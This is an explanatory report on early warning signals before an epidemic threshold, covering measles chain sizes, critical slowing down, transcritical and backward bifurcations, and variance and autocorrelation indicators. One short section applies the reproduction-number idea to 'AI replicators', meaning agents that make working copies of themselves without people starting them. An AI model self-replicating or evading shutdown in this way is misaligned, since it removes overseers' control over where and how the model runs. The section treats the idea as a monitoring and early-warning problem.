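# Early warning signals before an epidemic threshold: critical slowing down, small outbreaks and AI replicators

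## What would count as a warning before an epidemic?

Early warning signals of an epidemic are statistics, calculated from ordinary case reports, that should change in a predictable direction as a disease gets closer to sustaining its own spread. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. When R is below 1, each generation of cases tends to be smaller than the last, and every outbreak eventually dies out. The disease can sustain itself only if R is above 1, where each generation tends to be larger than the last, so R = 1 is called the *epidemic threshold*. A warning before an epidemic is evidence that R is rising towards 1 but has not yet reached it.

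R0 is the value R would take if everyone were susceptible, with no immunity from vaccination or past infection, whereas R is the value under present conditions. Measles has a very high R0. One infected person can infect nine out of ten close contacts who lack immunity, according to *Measles resurgence in England*. Vaccination lowers R by leaving the virus fewer people to infect, but it doesn't change R0.

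### Measles where vaccination is slipping

High vaccine uptake stopped measles from circulating continuously in the United Kingdom, but the virus kept arriving from abroad. An *import* is a case whose infection came from outside the population. An import and all the cases that descend from it form a *transmission chain*, and the chain's size is its total number of cases, including the import. In a *subcritical* population, where R is below 1, these chains die out, so the disease is present only because new imports keep arriving. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) describes such chains as "stuttering chains".

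In 1998 a paper, since discredited, linked the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. Average national uptake had reached 91% that year, and it later fell below 80%. *Measles Outbreaks in a Population with Declining Vaccine Uptake* (Jansen, Stollenwerk and colleagues, 2003) used the sizes of outbreaks in England and Wales to estimate the effect on R. It estimated R at 0.47 for 1995–1998 (90% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.55) and 0.82 for 1999–2002 (0.71 to 0.87). By the paper's formula, those values correspond to average outbreaks of just under four cases and about eleven cases, excluding cases that infected nobody.

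Both estimates are below 1, which implies that measles was not yet sustaining itself, but the country had moved much closer to the point where it could. Jansen and colleagues warned that measles might become endemic again if uptake stayed low. That prediction is hard to judge because several outbreaks followed between 2000 and 2013, mostly among children who had missed the vaccine, but a catch-up campaign for 10- to 16-year-olds then helped to halt transmission.

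Small changes in vaccine uptake can change R a lot, because R is roughly proportional to the share of people without immunity. If coverage with a perfect vaccine falls from 95% to 92%, the unprotected share rises from 5% to 8%. That is a 60% increase, and it would raise R by the same proportion, for example from 0.6 to 0.96. MMR coverage among American kindergarteners fell by the same three percentage points between the 2019–2020 and 2025–2026 school years, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). Kindergarteners are only one age group, so R for the whole country need not have risen by 60%.

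### Detection, forecasting and anticipation

People use "early warning" to mean at least three tasks, and a method that does one well may be useless for another.

*Detection* means noticing an outbreak that is already under way, and most practical effort has gone into it. In the University of Georgia's *Predicting epidemics* (2018), Eamon O'Dea, then a postdoctoral researcher in ecology, described very rapid detection after a disease has emerged as the state of the art. Official rulings can come even later. On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) announced that Bolivia, Mexico and the United States had lost their measles elimination status. A country loses that status when one strain has circulated for 12 months or more, so the ruling comes at least a year after the strain began to spread. By the time of the announcement, the United States had reported 5,412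 cases for the year, compared with fewer than 300 in 2024.

*Forecasting*, in the narrow sense, means predicting how large an outbreak will become after it starts. Drake (2005) argued in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* that the large role of chance in who meets whom fundamentally limits how precisely anyone can predict the final size. Nearness to the threshold is also a poor guide to final size. In *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, Brett and Rohani (2020) built a measure of whether a disease is approaching R = 1 and tested it on mumps in England. Among local areas that later had large outbreaks, they found no association between the measure and the size of the epidemic. This isn't a defect in the measure, because the number of people who catch a disease depends on how many are susceptible and how many carry it at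 the start, and a population can be very close to the threshold with few or many of either.

The rest of this report is about *anticipation*, which means recognising the coming loss of control while R is still below 1. O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, point out that a health service with such a warning could try to reverse or slow the change or, failing that, prepare for what is coming. An estimate of the distance to the threshold would also show whether a control programme was moving the population away from it.

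It is tempting to treat the first big outbreak as the moment when R passed 1. This is wrong in both directions.

A subcritical population can have a large outbreak. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* deals with the measles outbreak that began at the Disney theme parks in California, where 40 cases led to 91 more. That looks like runaway growth. But the paper's main estimate of R was 0.69, and at that value 40 cases should lead to about 89 more, spread over several generations, before the last chain ends. (A second estimate allowed R to be higher in the first generation outside the parks, and left open a value above 1 there. The uncertainty was too wide to settle it.)

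A population can be above the threshold without having a major outbreak. Even when the average case infects more than one other person, an imported case may infect nobody, or infect two people who infect nobody. In the simplest model of spread, the chance that a chain of infection dies out by luck is 1/R, so at R = 1.1, ten in eleven imported cases lead to no major outbreak. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, studied the resulting delay between R crossing 1 and the first major outbreak. During that delay, a population may see only small clusters of cases, much as it did before. They note that if measles breaks out after a long decline in vaccination, restoring uptake to its level the year before the outbreak may not be enough, since R may have passed 1 well before then. A warning should therefore come before R crosses 1, and a year without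 a major outbreak is weak evidence that it hasn't crossed already.

### Why small outbreaks carry information

Imported cases can provide a warning below the threshold because the outbreaks they cause grow larger, on average, well before any of them becomes unstoppable. When an infectious person arrives, the disease spreads as far as current conditions allow. At an R of 0.5, an import leads to an average of two cases, counting itself. The average rises to five when R is 0.8 and ten when R is 0.9.

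Engineers and ecologists can sometimes run this kind of test deliberately. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues note in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that one could disturb a system slightly and time its recovery, and that a slower recovery would mean the threshold is closer. A health department would not release measles into a city to time how long it takes to disappear, but travellers bring it in anyway, so the department only needs to count the cases that follow.

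A single chain of transmission provides very little information about R, however, so estimating R requires data from many imports. *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* (Gastañaduy, Funk and colleagues, 2019) analysed all 2,218 confirmed US cases from 2001 to 2017, when measles was not spreading continuously in the country. The cases fell into 490 single cases, 90 chains of two, and 116 outbreaks of three or more. About 70% of recorded introductions therefore led to no further known cases, while the largest outbreak reached 383 cases. Someone who saw only one of these events could have reached almost any conclusion about R.

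As a result, a population that the disease seldom reaches is the hardest to assess. When Brett and Rohani tested their measure on dengue in Puerto Rico, it gave one year's warning of the 2009 outbreak of one type of the virus. It could not have given more, because there were no earlier cases of that type to analyse.

### Counts over time and sizes of chains

The evidence can be either a *time series*, which gives the number of cases in each week or month, or a list of separate transmission chains and the size of each.

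A rise in cases doesn't necessarily mean that a country is nearer the epidemic threshold. Suppose a country records 20 measles cases a month and, some years later, 40. Imports may have doubled from 10 a month to 20 while R stayed at 0.5, in which case the country is no nearer the threshold. Imports may instead have stayed at 10 while R rose from 0.5 to 0.75, halfway from its earlier value to the threshold of 1. Or doctors may just have begun to report a larger share of the cases they saw. The average count is the same in all three scenarios, but the average chain has four cases in the second and two in the first. Monthly counts in the second should also swing more widely and stay high or low for longer, for reasons derived in a later section.

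To collect a time series, people need to know when cases occurred but not who infected whom. The record must be long and regular, and reporting must stay much the same or change in ways the analyst can allow for. The theory also requires R to change slowly compared with the length of an infection, so that the counts have time to reflect each value of R. In 2018 O'Dea hoped that statistics based on slow recovery would separate a real rise in transmission from a rise in reporting, though he cautioned that his team had not yet validated its model on real data. The difficulty is greatest when case numbers are low, which is also when a warning would be most valuable. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, published in 2026, notes that random noise can then hide the signal of early transmission, and that many infected people never learn of their infection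 or never report it.

A list of chains gives a more direct measure of R but takes far more work to compile. Brett and Rohani note that the method needs enough independent outbreaks for a reliable estimate and chains with clear boundaries, and that these requirements often aren't met. American health departments investigate each measles case and try to link it to others. Gastañaduy and colleagues checked these links against the timing of measles transmission. If no case had appeared 6 to 18 days before a supposed secondary case, they removed the link and treated that case as the start of a new chain.

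Even with this much care, the list has gaps. The American data contain 696 separate chains, including single cases, but only 573 imported cases, so at least 123 chains have no known imported source. Either somebody brought the virus in unnoticed, or investigators missed a link and counted one chain as two. Missed links make chains look shorter than they were, which lowers the estimate of R. Surveillance data also tend to misrepresent single cases, so Jansen and colleagues left them out and used a formula that allows for their absence. Doing the same with the American data would exclude seven chains in ten.

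### Where the idea comes from

The time-series approach began outside medicine. O'Dea and colleagues credit Wissel with pointing out in 1984 that a system recovers more and more slowly from disturbances as it nears a threshold, and that this slowing could reveal the threshold in advance. The effect is called *critical slowing down*. In 2009 Scheffer and colleagues gathered the evidence from lakes, climate, financial markets and epileptic seizures, and argued that systems near a critical point behave alike whatever they are made of. They derived three signs: slower recovery, stronger correlation between successive observations, and larger variance. O'Regan and Drake (2013) applied the theory to epidemics in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*. They worked out the expected signals in two standard disease models and tested them in simulations. The signals predicted the approach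 to elimination very well, but the approach to emergence was much harder to detect.

Brett and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the earlier mathematics assumed many cases, with fluctuations that follow a bell curve, whereas a disease that has not yet emerged has a handful of cases and often none. They used a model that counts individual imports, infections and recoveries instead, and the signals reappeared in their simulations. In *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (2022), Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues wrote that empirical studies of slowing down in disease were still scarce. Estimates from chain sizes have a separate and older history in epidemiology, and the British measles paper used them to warn of epidemics ten years before O'Regan and Drake's work.

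### Programs that copy themselves

Computer programs that copy themselves also have a reproduction number, R, and so do *AI replicators*. An AI replicator is an AI agent, or a text that agents pass to one another, that causes further working copies of itself without a person starting each one. Its R is the average number of further working copies that one copy causes. An import is a copy that a person starts, whether as an experiment, by accident or out of malice. While R is below 1, copies fail or get shut down faster than they replace themselves, so each incident ends on its own. Such incidents would be small, scattered and easy to dismiss one at a time, like a few measles cases among travellers.

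This raises the same question of whether a record of small incidents could show that R was rising before any replicator could sustain itself. Scheffer and colleagues' argument that details matter little near a threshold is a reason to ask, but it is far from an answer. Their signals appear when conditions shift gradually and disturbances keep arriving, whereas one new AI model could in principle raise R from well below 1 to well above it on the day of its release.

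## How does crossing R = 1 differ from a sudden tipping point?

Much of the research on critical slowing down concerns systems that collapse suddenly, such as lakes and overgrazed land. Critical slowing down also occurs in a disease as R approaches 1, but the change at the threshold is usually much gentler. The long-run number of infected people rises gradually from zero as R rises above 1, and if vaccination brings R back below 1, the disease dies out again.

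### The simplest epidemic model

The SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible) describes an infection that leaves no immunity, so people can catch it again as soon as they recover. Let y be the infected share of the population. Each infected person would cause β new infections per unit of time if everyone else were susceptible, but only a share 1 − y is. Infected people recover at rate γ. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

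dy/dt = βy(1 − y) − γy

An equilibrium is a value of y at which new infections and recoveries balance. One equilibrium is y = 0, where nobody has the disease. We find the other by dividing by y and solving β(1 − y) = γ, which gives y = 1 − γ/β. Since R0 = β/γ, this *endemic* equilibrium is 1 − 1/R0. It is negative, and so meaningless, when R0 is below 1. At R0 = 1 it coincides with the disease-free equilibrium at zero. Above that it grows smoothly, to 1% of the population at R0 = 1.01, 9% at 1.1 and 50% at 2.

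The two equilibria also exchange stability at R0 = 1. When few people are infected, 1 − y is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt ≈ γ(R0 − 1)y, so a small number of infections shrinks if R0 is below 1 and grows if R0 is above 1. Near the endemic equilibrium, small deviations shrink at the rate γ(R0 − 1), which makes this equilibrium stable when R0 is above 1. Mathematicians call a point where two equilibria meet and swap stability a *transcritical bifurcation*.

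While infections are rare, R and R0 are almost equal in this model. Once the disease is common, R falls below R0 because fewer people are left to infect, and at the endemic equilibrium R is exactly 1.

Measles leaves lasting immunity, so modelling it requires the SIR model (susceptible–infected–recovered). O'Regan and Drake show that the same exchange happens in this model, but at a much lower level of infection. With their values for a childhood disease (an R0 of 17, infections lasting 22 days and lifetimes of 50 years), about 0.1% of an unvaccinated population is infected at any one time in the long run. The first epidemic can infect a far larger share, but its size also rises continuously from zero as R increases past 1. In the standard model, about 2% of susceptible people eventually catch the disease if R starts at 1.01, 18% if it starts at 1.1, and 80% if it starts at 2.

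### A fishery that does not come back

At a *fold bifurcation*, by contrast, a stable equilibrium disappears and the system moves to a distant state. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes how this can happen in lakes. Adult fish of some species eat the smaller fish that compete with their young. While adults are plentiful, the competitors stay scarce and the young survive. If people catch too many adults, the competitors multiply and fewer young fish grow up, so the number of adults falls further. Reducing the catch to its level just before the collapse may not bring the fish back, because the competitors are now abundant.

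Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, studied a fold in a classic model of grazing. Vegetation V grows towards a maximum of 10 units, and animals eat it at a rate set by the grazing pressure c:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV²/(V² + 1)

As c rises, the vegetation thins gradually to about 4.8 units. At c ≈ 2.60 this equilibrium meets an unstable one, both vanish, and the vegetation falls to about 0.4 units. It recovers only when c drops below about 1.79, nearly a third less than the pressure that caused the collapse. Between those two values, the land can be green or nearly bare depending on its history, a dependence called *hysteresis*.

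The SIS model has no hysteresis, so bringing R0 slightly below 1 is enough to end the epidemic. If R0 rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and then returns to 0.9, the infected share eventually goes from zero to 9% and back to zero. The return may take months, and it doesn't undo the harm to people who fell ill.

### How quickly recovery slows

Recovery slows before both kinds of threshold, but in different ways. In the SIS model with R0 below 1, a small excess of infections shrinks at a rate of γ(1 − R0), which is proportional to the distance from the threshold. If an infection lasts a week on average, γ is 1 per week, and the excess falls to about 37% of its original size in two weeks at R0 = 0.5, ten weeks at 0.9 and 100 weeks at 0.99.

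Kuehn (2011) points out in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* that the recovery rate near a fold is proportional to the square root of the distance from the threshold. The simplest equation with a fold is dx/dt = d − x², where d is that distance. Its stable equilibrium is x = √d, and small deviations from it shrink at the rate 2√d.

When a system has covered 90% of the distance to a transcritical point such as R = 1, its recovery rate has fallen to 10% of its starting value. At a fold, where a system tips suddenly, the rate has fallen only to 32% by that stage, and the rest of the drop comes in the last 10% of the distance. If R rises steadily, the recovery rate before an epidemic falls in a straight line, and an analyst who could measure it well enough could extend the line to estimate when it will reach zero.

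Kéfi and colleagues cautioned that the available indicators could show change relative to a baseline but could not measure the distance to a transition. Epidemiologists have an advantage because they often know how long an infection lasts. If infections last a week and case numbers recover from a disturbance at a rate of 0.1 per week, then R is 0.9.

Kuehn classes the transcritical bifurcation, like the fold, as a "critical transition". In his equation x can be negative, and a negative x moves away from the equilibrium once the system reaches the threshold. But the number of infected people can't be negative, so only the side of the bifurcation where change is gradual applies to an epidemic.

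### Imports round off the threshold

In the equation above, the disease cannot return once it has died out. To allow for imports, O'Regan and Drake add the term η(1 − y), where η is the small rate at which each susceptible person catches the disease from an outside source. If η is above zero, y = 0 is no longer an equilibrium, because new infections keep arriving. The model then has a single equilibrium, which is always positive and stable, so strictly speaking it has no bifurcation.

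The table applies this model to a town of 100,000 people, where infections last a week on average and about one imported case arrives each week. It shows how many people would be infected at any one time in the long run if R0 stayed at each value.

| R0 | Infected, no imports | Infected, one import a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 92 |
| 1 | 0 | 316 |
| 1.01 | 990 | 1,081 |
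| 1.1 | 9,091 | 9,100 |

Without imported cases, the number of infections stays at zero up to R0 = 1 and then starts to climb. With them, it curves upwards both below and above 1, with no kink at the threshold. Imported cases matter most just below the threshold, where each one starts a long chain of infections. They hardly matter far above it, because nearly all infections come from within the town.

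Imported infections also stop recovery from slowing without limit. At R0 = 1 in this town, a small excess of infections would still shrink to 37% of its size in about three years. O'Regan and Drake therefore treat the model without imports as a limiting case, which is a good approximation when imports are few.

### Why cases take off late

The numbers in the table assume that R0 has stopped changing. If R keeps rising, infections lag far behind the rise in R. Suppose again that γ is 1 per week and that R rises by 0.01 a week. When R reaches 1, cases are neither growing nor shrinking, and t weeks later they are growing by about t% a week. This growth compounds, so after t weeks the cases present when R reached 1 have multiplied by exp(0.005t²). That is only about 1.6-fold after 10 weeks and 7-fold after 20, but 90-fold after 30 and almost 3,000-fold after 40, if enough susceptible people remain.

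Imports add to this growth but don't remove the lag. If R in the same town rose at this speed from well below 1, about 13 people would be infected when R passed 1, and about 180 would be infected twenty weeks later. By then R0 would be 1.2. If R0 stayed at that level, almost 17,000 people in the town would eventually be infected at a time.

This lag is called *bifurcation delay*, and Kuehn argues that predictions of critical transitions have to allow for it. O'Regan and Drake found it in an SIS model in which vaccination coverage started at 96% and fell by 0.2 percentage points a year. Coverage fell below the 90% threshold after 30 years, but infections stayed low long afterwards and then rose rapidly. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) describes a similar delay in an SIR model where population size changes slowly. The delay does not depend on chance, so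 it adds to the wait for an imported case that happens to start a major outbreak.

The delay before cases surge can make a gentle threshold look like a sudden tipping point. Someone who saw only the case counts would see a long quiet period and then a surge, and might conclude that the system had just tipped, although months had passed since R crossed 1. The more slowly R rises, the less it exceeds 1 by the time cases have grown by a given amount. If R rises by 0.01 a week, it is 1.2 when cases have grown 7-fold. If it rises by 0.001 a week, the same growth takes 63 weeks, but R is then only about 1.06, so a smaller reduction would bring it back below 1.

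### When an epidemic can jump

Some disease models do have a sudden jump at R = 1, where R is the value while the disease is rare. In these models, an endemic equilibrium already exists alongside the disease-free one when R is slightly below 1. This is called a *backward bifurcation* because the endemic equilibria extend from the threshold towards lower values of R. *Dynamics of a mathematical model of virus spreading* (2023) notes that the bifurcation at the threshold is commonly still transcritical. The jump is possible because the endemic equilibria that branch off there are unstable, and at a lower R they meet a stable set of endemic equilibria at a fold.

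*An SIRS-model considering waning efficiency and periodic re-vaccination* (Páez Chávez, Gökçe et al., 2025) gives an example with a vaccine that is 50% effective. As R passes 1, the long-run infected share jumps from zero to about 4.4% instead of rising gradually. To end the epidemic, R then has to fall below about 0.67, where the fold lies, not just below 1. At R = 0.8, the population can stay free of the disease or have about 3% of people infected, and a large enough influx of cases can move it from the first state to the second.

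The reason is that an established disease makes more people susceptible than a newly arrived one would find. Without the disease, nearly everyone in the model is eventually vaccinated and has some protection. Once it circulates, vaccinated people catch it, recover, lose their immunity after about 100 days and become fully susceptible again. Vaccination is too slow to protect them all before they are exposed to the virus.

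Vaccines seem unlikely to cause a backward bifurcation in practice. In *Dose-limited interventions in an epidemiological model*, Abdramane, Djimramadji and colleagues (2026) tried 500,000 combinations of disease and vaccine characteristics and found one in only 757 (0.15%). In all 757, immunity from infection had to fade much faster than immunity from vaccination, typically lasting 16 days compared with two and a half years. They judged such combinations biologically implausible for the diseases they considered. Measles doesn't fit this pattern because people who recover from it are normally immune for life. *A model for cholera with infectiousness of deceased individuals and vaccination* (2025) also rules out a vaccine-induced backward bifurcation where cholera spreads mainly through water.

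Other causes may be more realistic. Abdramane and colleagues note that models with limited treatment capacity often have backward bifurcations. When clinics are full, additional patients go untreated, stay infectious for longer and infect more people. *Backward Bifurcation and Control in Transmission Dynamics of Arboviral Diseases* (2015) identifies deaths from the disease as another possible cause. The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Human-vector malaria transmission model* (2020), infection can persist until R0 falls to about 0.29, whereas in *Backward bifurcation arising from decline of immunity against emerging infectious diseases* (2024) it can persist only down to about 0.97. These results come from equations with chosen parameter values, so they show that a jump is possible but not that any real disease has made one.

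Slowing down doesn't indicate which kind of threshold a population is approaching. In Páez Chávez and colleagues' model, a few infections die away below the threshold at the rate γ(1 − R), exactly as in the SIS model. Two populations at R = 0.95 could therefore show the same warning signs, although after crossing the threshold, infections would rise gradually in one and jump to a level that would be hard to reverse in the other.

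### Slowing down without a collapse, and collapse without slowing down

Kéfi and colleagues tested whether the usual warning signals appear only before sudden collapses. In their grazing model, they lowered the maximum amount of vegetation from 10 units, where vegetation collapses suddenly, to 5.2, where it declines steeply but continuously, and then to 2, where it declines gently and there is no threshold. Variance and autocorrelation, the two main signals of slowing down, rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gentle one.

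They also simulated a transcritical bifurcation with a simpler grazing model, and both signals peaked at the threshold. That model is mathematically the same as the SIS model, with plant growth in place of transmission and grazing in place of recovery, so the result applies to epidemics. However, the simulation approached the threshold from the side where the vegetation survives, which corresponds to a disease on its way to elimination.

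Boettiger and colleagues call signals before gradual transitions effectively "false positives", because a manager who fears a sudden collapse may get a warning when no collapse is coming. A health department would still find that warning useful, since it wants to prevent sustained spread from starting. It would get a false alarm if R rose to 0.95 and stayed there, because the slowing would be real but no epidemic would follow.

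The signals can also appear when R0 isn't changing. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026), in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, showed that random fluctuations can grow during an ordinary SIR epidemic because of how susceptible and infected numbers affect each other. They hope to use this growth to anticipate waves of infection. Their result gives anyone watching for R = 1 another reason to check what else could have made the counts more variable.

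Some abrupt changes come without any slowing. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a three-species food chain in which a slight increase in environmental randomness drove the top predator extinct, and the variance of each species did not change beforehand. A large outside shock can also move a system before it has time to slow down, and R can rise in a single step. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed that the standard signals can be absent even before a fold. In their model of a population with juveniles, adults and predators, the signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only if the random disturbances affected juveniles alone.

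Slowing down therefore measures how close a system is to losing stability, but it is little help in predicting how bad the result will be. In the SIS model at R0 = 0.95, the number of infections returns to normal equally slowly after a disturbance whether R0 later levels off at 1.05, with about 5% of people infected, or rises to 2, with half of them infected. The return is also equally slow for a cold and for a disease that kills a tenth of the people it infects, provided the infections last equally long.

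## Why do case counts vary more and persist longer near the threshold?

When R is well below 1, most chains of infection end quickly, and case numbers soon return to their usual level. When R is just below 1, a few chains grow large and take a long time to die out. Case numbers therefore vary more and stay high for longer. A simple model of individual infections lets us calculate both effects exactly.

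### Imports, infections and recoveries

The *birth–death–immigration model* follows n, the number of people who are infected at the moment. Three kinds of event change it:

- An import adds one case. Imports arrive at rate ν.
- An infection adds one case. Each current case causes new ones at rate β, so this happens at rate βn.
- The end of a case, usually by recovery, removes one. Each case ends at rate γ, so this happens at rate γn.

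These are average rates, and the events happen at random. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, so R, the average number of new cases each case causes, is β/γ. The model ignores that infections use up susceptible people, which is reasonable while cases are few. It also assumes that case numbers respond much faster than R changes.

The *mean* follows from balancing gains and losses. On average, n rises by ν + βn and falls by γn per unit of time. These are equal when n is

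mean = ν/(γ − β)

The *variance* measures how widely n swings around its mean, and it also comes from a balance. Every event moves n up or down by one, which adds to the spread. In the long run, cases begin as often as they end, so there are 2γ × mean events per unit of time. Meanwhile, deviations from the mean shrink at rate γ − β, so their squares, which make up the variance, shrink at twice that rate. Setting 2(γ − β) × variance equal to 2γ × mean gives

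variance = νγ/(γ − β)²

As R rises towards 1, the gap between γ and β closes. Halving the gap doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

Dividing the variance by the mean gives the *index of dispersion*, 1/(1 − R). It equals 1 when there is no transmission, because all cases are independent imports, and it grows as more cases arrive in clusters. The average size of a chain is also 1/(1 − R).

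*Autocorrelation* measures persistence as the correlation between two counts separated by a time τ, the *lag*. Deviations shrink at rate γ − β, so on average a fraction exp(−(γ − β)τ) of any excess remains after a time τ, and the autocorrelation at lag τ equals this fraction. The *correlation time*, 1/(γ − β), is how long the autocorrelation takes to fall to 37%. It grows without limit as R approaches 1, and this growth is called critical slowing down.

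Brett and colleagues derived all these formulas from an exact solution of the model. The table gives their values for a disease that lasts a week on average (γ = 1 per week) and arrives once a fortnight (ν = 0.5 per week).

| Indicator | Formula | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ν/(γ − β) | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | νγ/(γ − β)² | 2 | 50 |
| Index of dispersion | 1/(1 − R) | 2 | 10 |
| One-week autocorrelation | exp(−(γ − β)) | 0.61 | 0.90 |
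| Correlation time | 1/(γ − β) | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Coefficient of variation | √(γ/ν) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The last row shows that an indicator borrowed from another field may not work here. Ecologists often use the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the mean. Here the standard deviation and the mean grow in proportion, so the coefficient doesn't change with R.

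Other candidate warning signals include *skewness* (how lopsided the distribution is), *kurtosis* (how often extreme values occur) and a shift in the *power spectrum* from fast fluctuations to slow ones, all listed in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012). In the example above, skewness rises only from 2.1 to 2.7. Brett and colleagues also tried two measures from information theory. *Shannon entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the counts are, rose reliably in their simulations, but *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how hard a series is to compress, was a poor guide to R.

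The formulas work best in large populations. Brett and colleagues compared them with simulations in which infections used up susceptible people, and the indicators still rose before the threshold, but by less than the formulas predict. Long-lasting immunity weakened the indicators further, because each case removes a susceptible person for years. With temporary immunity and only 100 people, the indicators barely changed with R.

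### More imports or more transmission?

As in the earlier measles example, the average number of cases can double either because imports double or because R rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The other indicators help tell these causes apart.

The table compares the two changes, starting from the weekly disease above at R = 0.5.

| | Before | Imports double | R rises to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 2 |
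| Variance | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Index of dispersion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One-week autocorrelation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Doubling the imports is like adding the counts from two separate towns with the same R. The mean and variance both double, so their ratio stays the same. The combined count is also no more persistent, because each town's transmission chains last just as long. A higher R makes the chains larger and longer. If the mean rises while the variance-to-mean ratio and autocorrelation stay flat, extra imports are a better explanation than extra transmission.

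This test assumes that imports arrive independently and at a steady rate within each period. If a tour group brings in five cases at once, the dispersion rises even though R hasn't changed. The autocorrelation doesn't rise, because an excess of cases still shrinks at the same rate. It therefore helps to check both dispersion and autocorrelation. But if imports stay high for months and then low for months, as they might with seasonal travel, both can rise without any change in R.

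### O'Regan and Drake's approximation

O'Regan and Drake started from the SIS and SIR models, in which infections do use up susceptible people. They used a standard approximation for large populations, van Kampen's *system-size expansion*, which splits the number of infected people, I, into a smooth trend and a random part:

I = Nφ + √N ζ

N is the population size, φ is the infected share the model would predict without chance, and ζ is the random fluctuation. Fluctuations in the number of cases grow with the square root of N, so chance matters less in large populations. If the population is 100 times as large, the fluctuations are only ten times as large.

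O'Regan and Drake substituted this expression into the equations for the probability of each number of cases and sorted the terms by size. The largest terms give the ordinary SIS equation for φ. The next largest describe how ζ behaves: random events keep pushing it away from zero, with a strength Q, and it returns at a rate |λ|. Here λ is the *dominant eigenvalue*, the rate at which a small deviation grows if λ is positive or shrinks if it is negative. For the SIS model, this gives

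variance of ζ = Q/(2|λ|)

autocorrelation of ζ = exp(−|λ|τ)

When few infections are imported, λ is close to zero near R = 1, so the variance and autocorrelation rise. The SIR model is harder to analyze because the numbers of susceptible and infected people fluctuate together. O'Regan and Drake had to calculate its autocorrelation numerically, but they again predicted that both indicators would rise before a disease emerges.

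When infections are rare, |λ| is close to γ − β and Q is close to 2γφ. The variance of the number infected is then γNφ/(γ − β), the same as in the birth–death–immigration model. The approximation therefore gets the variance right even when there are few cases, but it wrongly assumes that the number infected follows a normal distribution.

In the example at R = 0.9, the mean number of cases is 5 and the standard deviation is about 7. A bell curve with those values would give a 24% chance of a negative number. In the exact solution, the number of cases is zero 28% of the time and occasionally very large. O'Regan and Drake acknowledged that their approximation cannot describe a disease dying out by chance, which happens often below the threshold.

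The mean number of cases rises closer to the threshold, but the standard deviation stays at 1.41 times the mean, so a bell curve fits just as badly. A bell curve would fit much better with more imports. With 20 a week, the standard deviation would be only 22% of the mean.

The two approaches also differ over the coefficient of variation. O'Regan and Drake predicted that it would fall as emergence approached if case numbers kept pace with R, but that in the SIS model it would rise if R increased too quickly for case numbers to keep up. Because the coefficient can stay flat, fall or rise, its trend is hard to interpret.

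### Weekly reports instead of current cases

The formulas so far describe how many people are infected at one moment, but health departments usually count new cases over a week or a month. O'Dea and Drake (2018), in *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission*, used formulas for the number of cases that end in each period, assuming that doctors report patients at about the time they isolate them.

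With complete reporting, the weekly count in the example has the same mean as before and almost the same dispersion (1.9 at R = 0.5 and 9.7 at R = 0.9). The one-week autocorrelation is lower, falling from 0.61 to 0.33 at R = 0.5 and from 0.90 to 0.84 at R = 0.9. Changing the import rate still affects neither the dispersion nor the autocorrelation, so the test for extra imports also works on weekly reports. Missed and mistaken reports complicate matters further.

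The dispersion also depends on the length of the reporting period. If the same population reported cases daily, the dispersion at R = 0.9 would be only 2.3, because a single day is too short to capture much of a cluster. *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* (Southall, Tildesley and Dyson, 2020) used a simpler approximation in which the variance of new cases equals their mean. Under this approximation, the variance rises before a disease emerges only because the mean does. The approximation is best for short periods. For weekly counts at R = 0.9, it would miss about nine-tenths of the variance in this example.

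### Looking for a trend in one record

The formulas describe averages over many possible histories, whereas a health department has only one. The usual solution is to calculate each indicator repeatedly within a moving window. For ten years of weekly counts, the procedure might be:

1. Choose a window, such as 260 weeks. Dakos and colleagues used windows half as long as the record.
2. Remove the slow trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the counts. A common choice is a *Gaussian filter*, a moving average that gives the most weight to the nearest weeks.
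3. Calculate the variance or autocorrelation of what remains in weeks 1 to 260.
4. Move the window forward by a week and repeat until it reaches the end of the record.

This produces 261 values of the indicator. *Kendall's τ* measures whether they tend to rise (it has nothing to do with the lag τ above). It compares every pair of values and counts how often the later one is higher:

Kendall's τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

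A series that always rises scores 1, and one that always falls scores −1. The values 1.8, 2.3, 2.1 and 3.0 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A positive τ is weak evidence by itself, because τ should be positive about half the time by chance even if nothing is changing. Even so, *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* counts any positive value before a transition as a successful warning. A better test is whether τ is higher in records that approach the threshold than in comparable records that do not.

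The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well τ separates the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen record approaching the threshold has a higher τ than a randomly chosen record from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of correct warnings against the share of false alarms as the alarm level changes.

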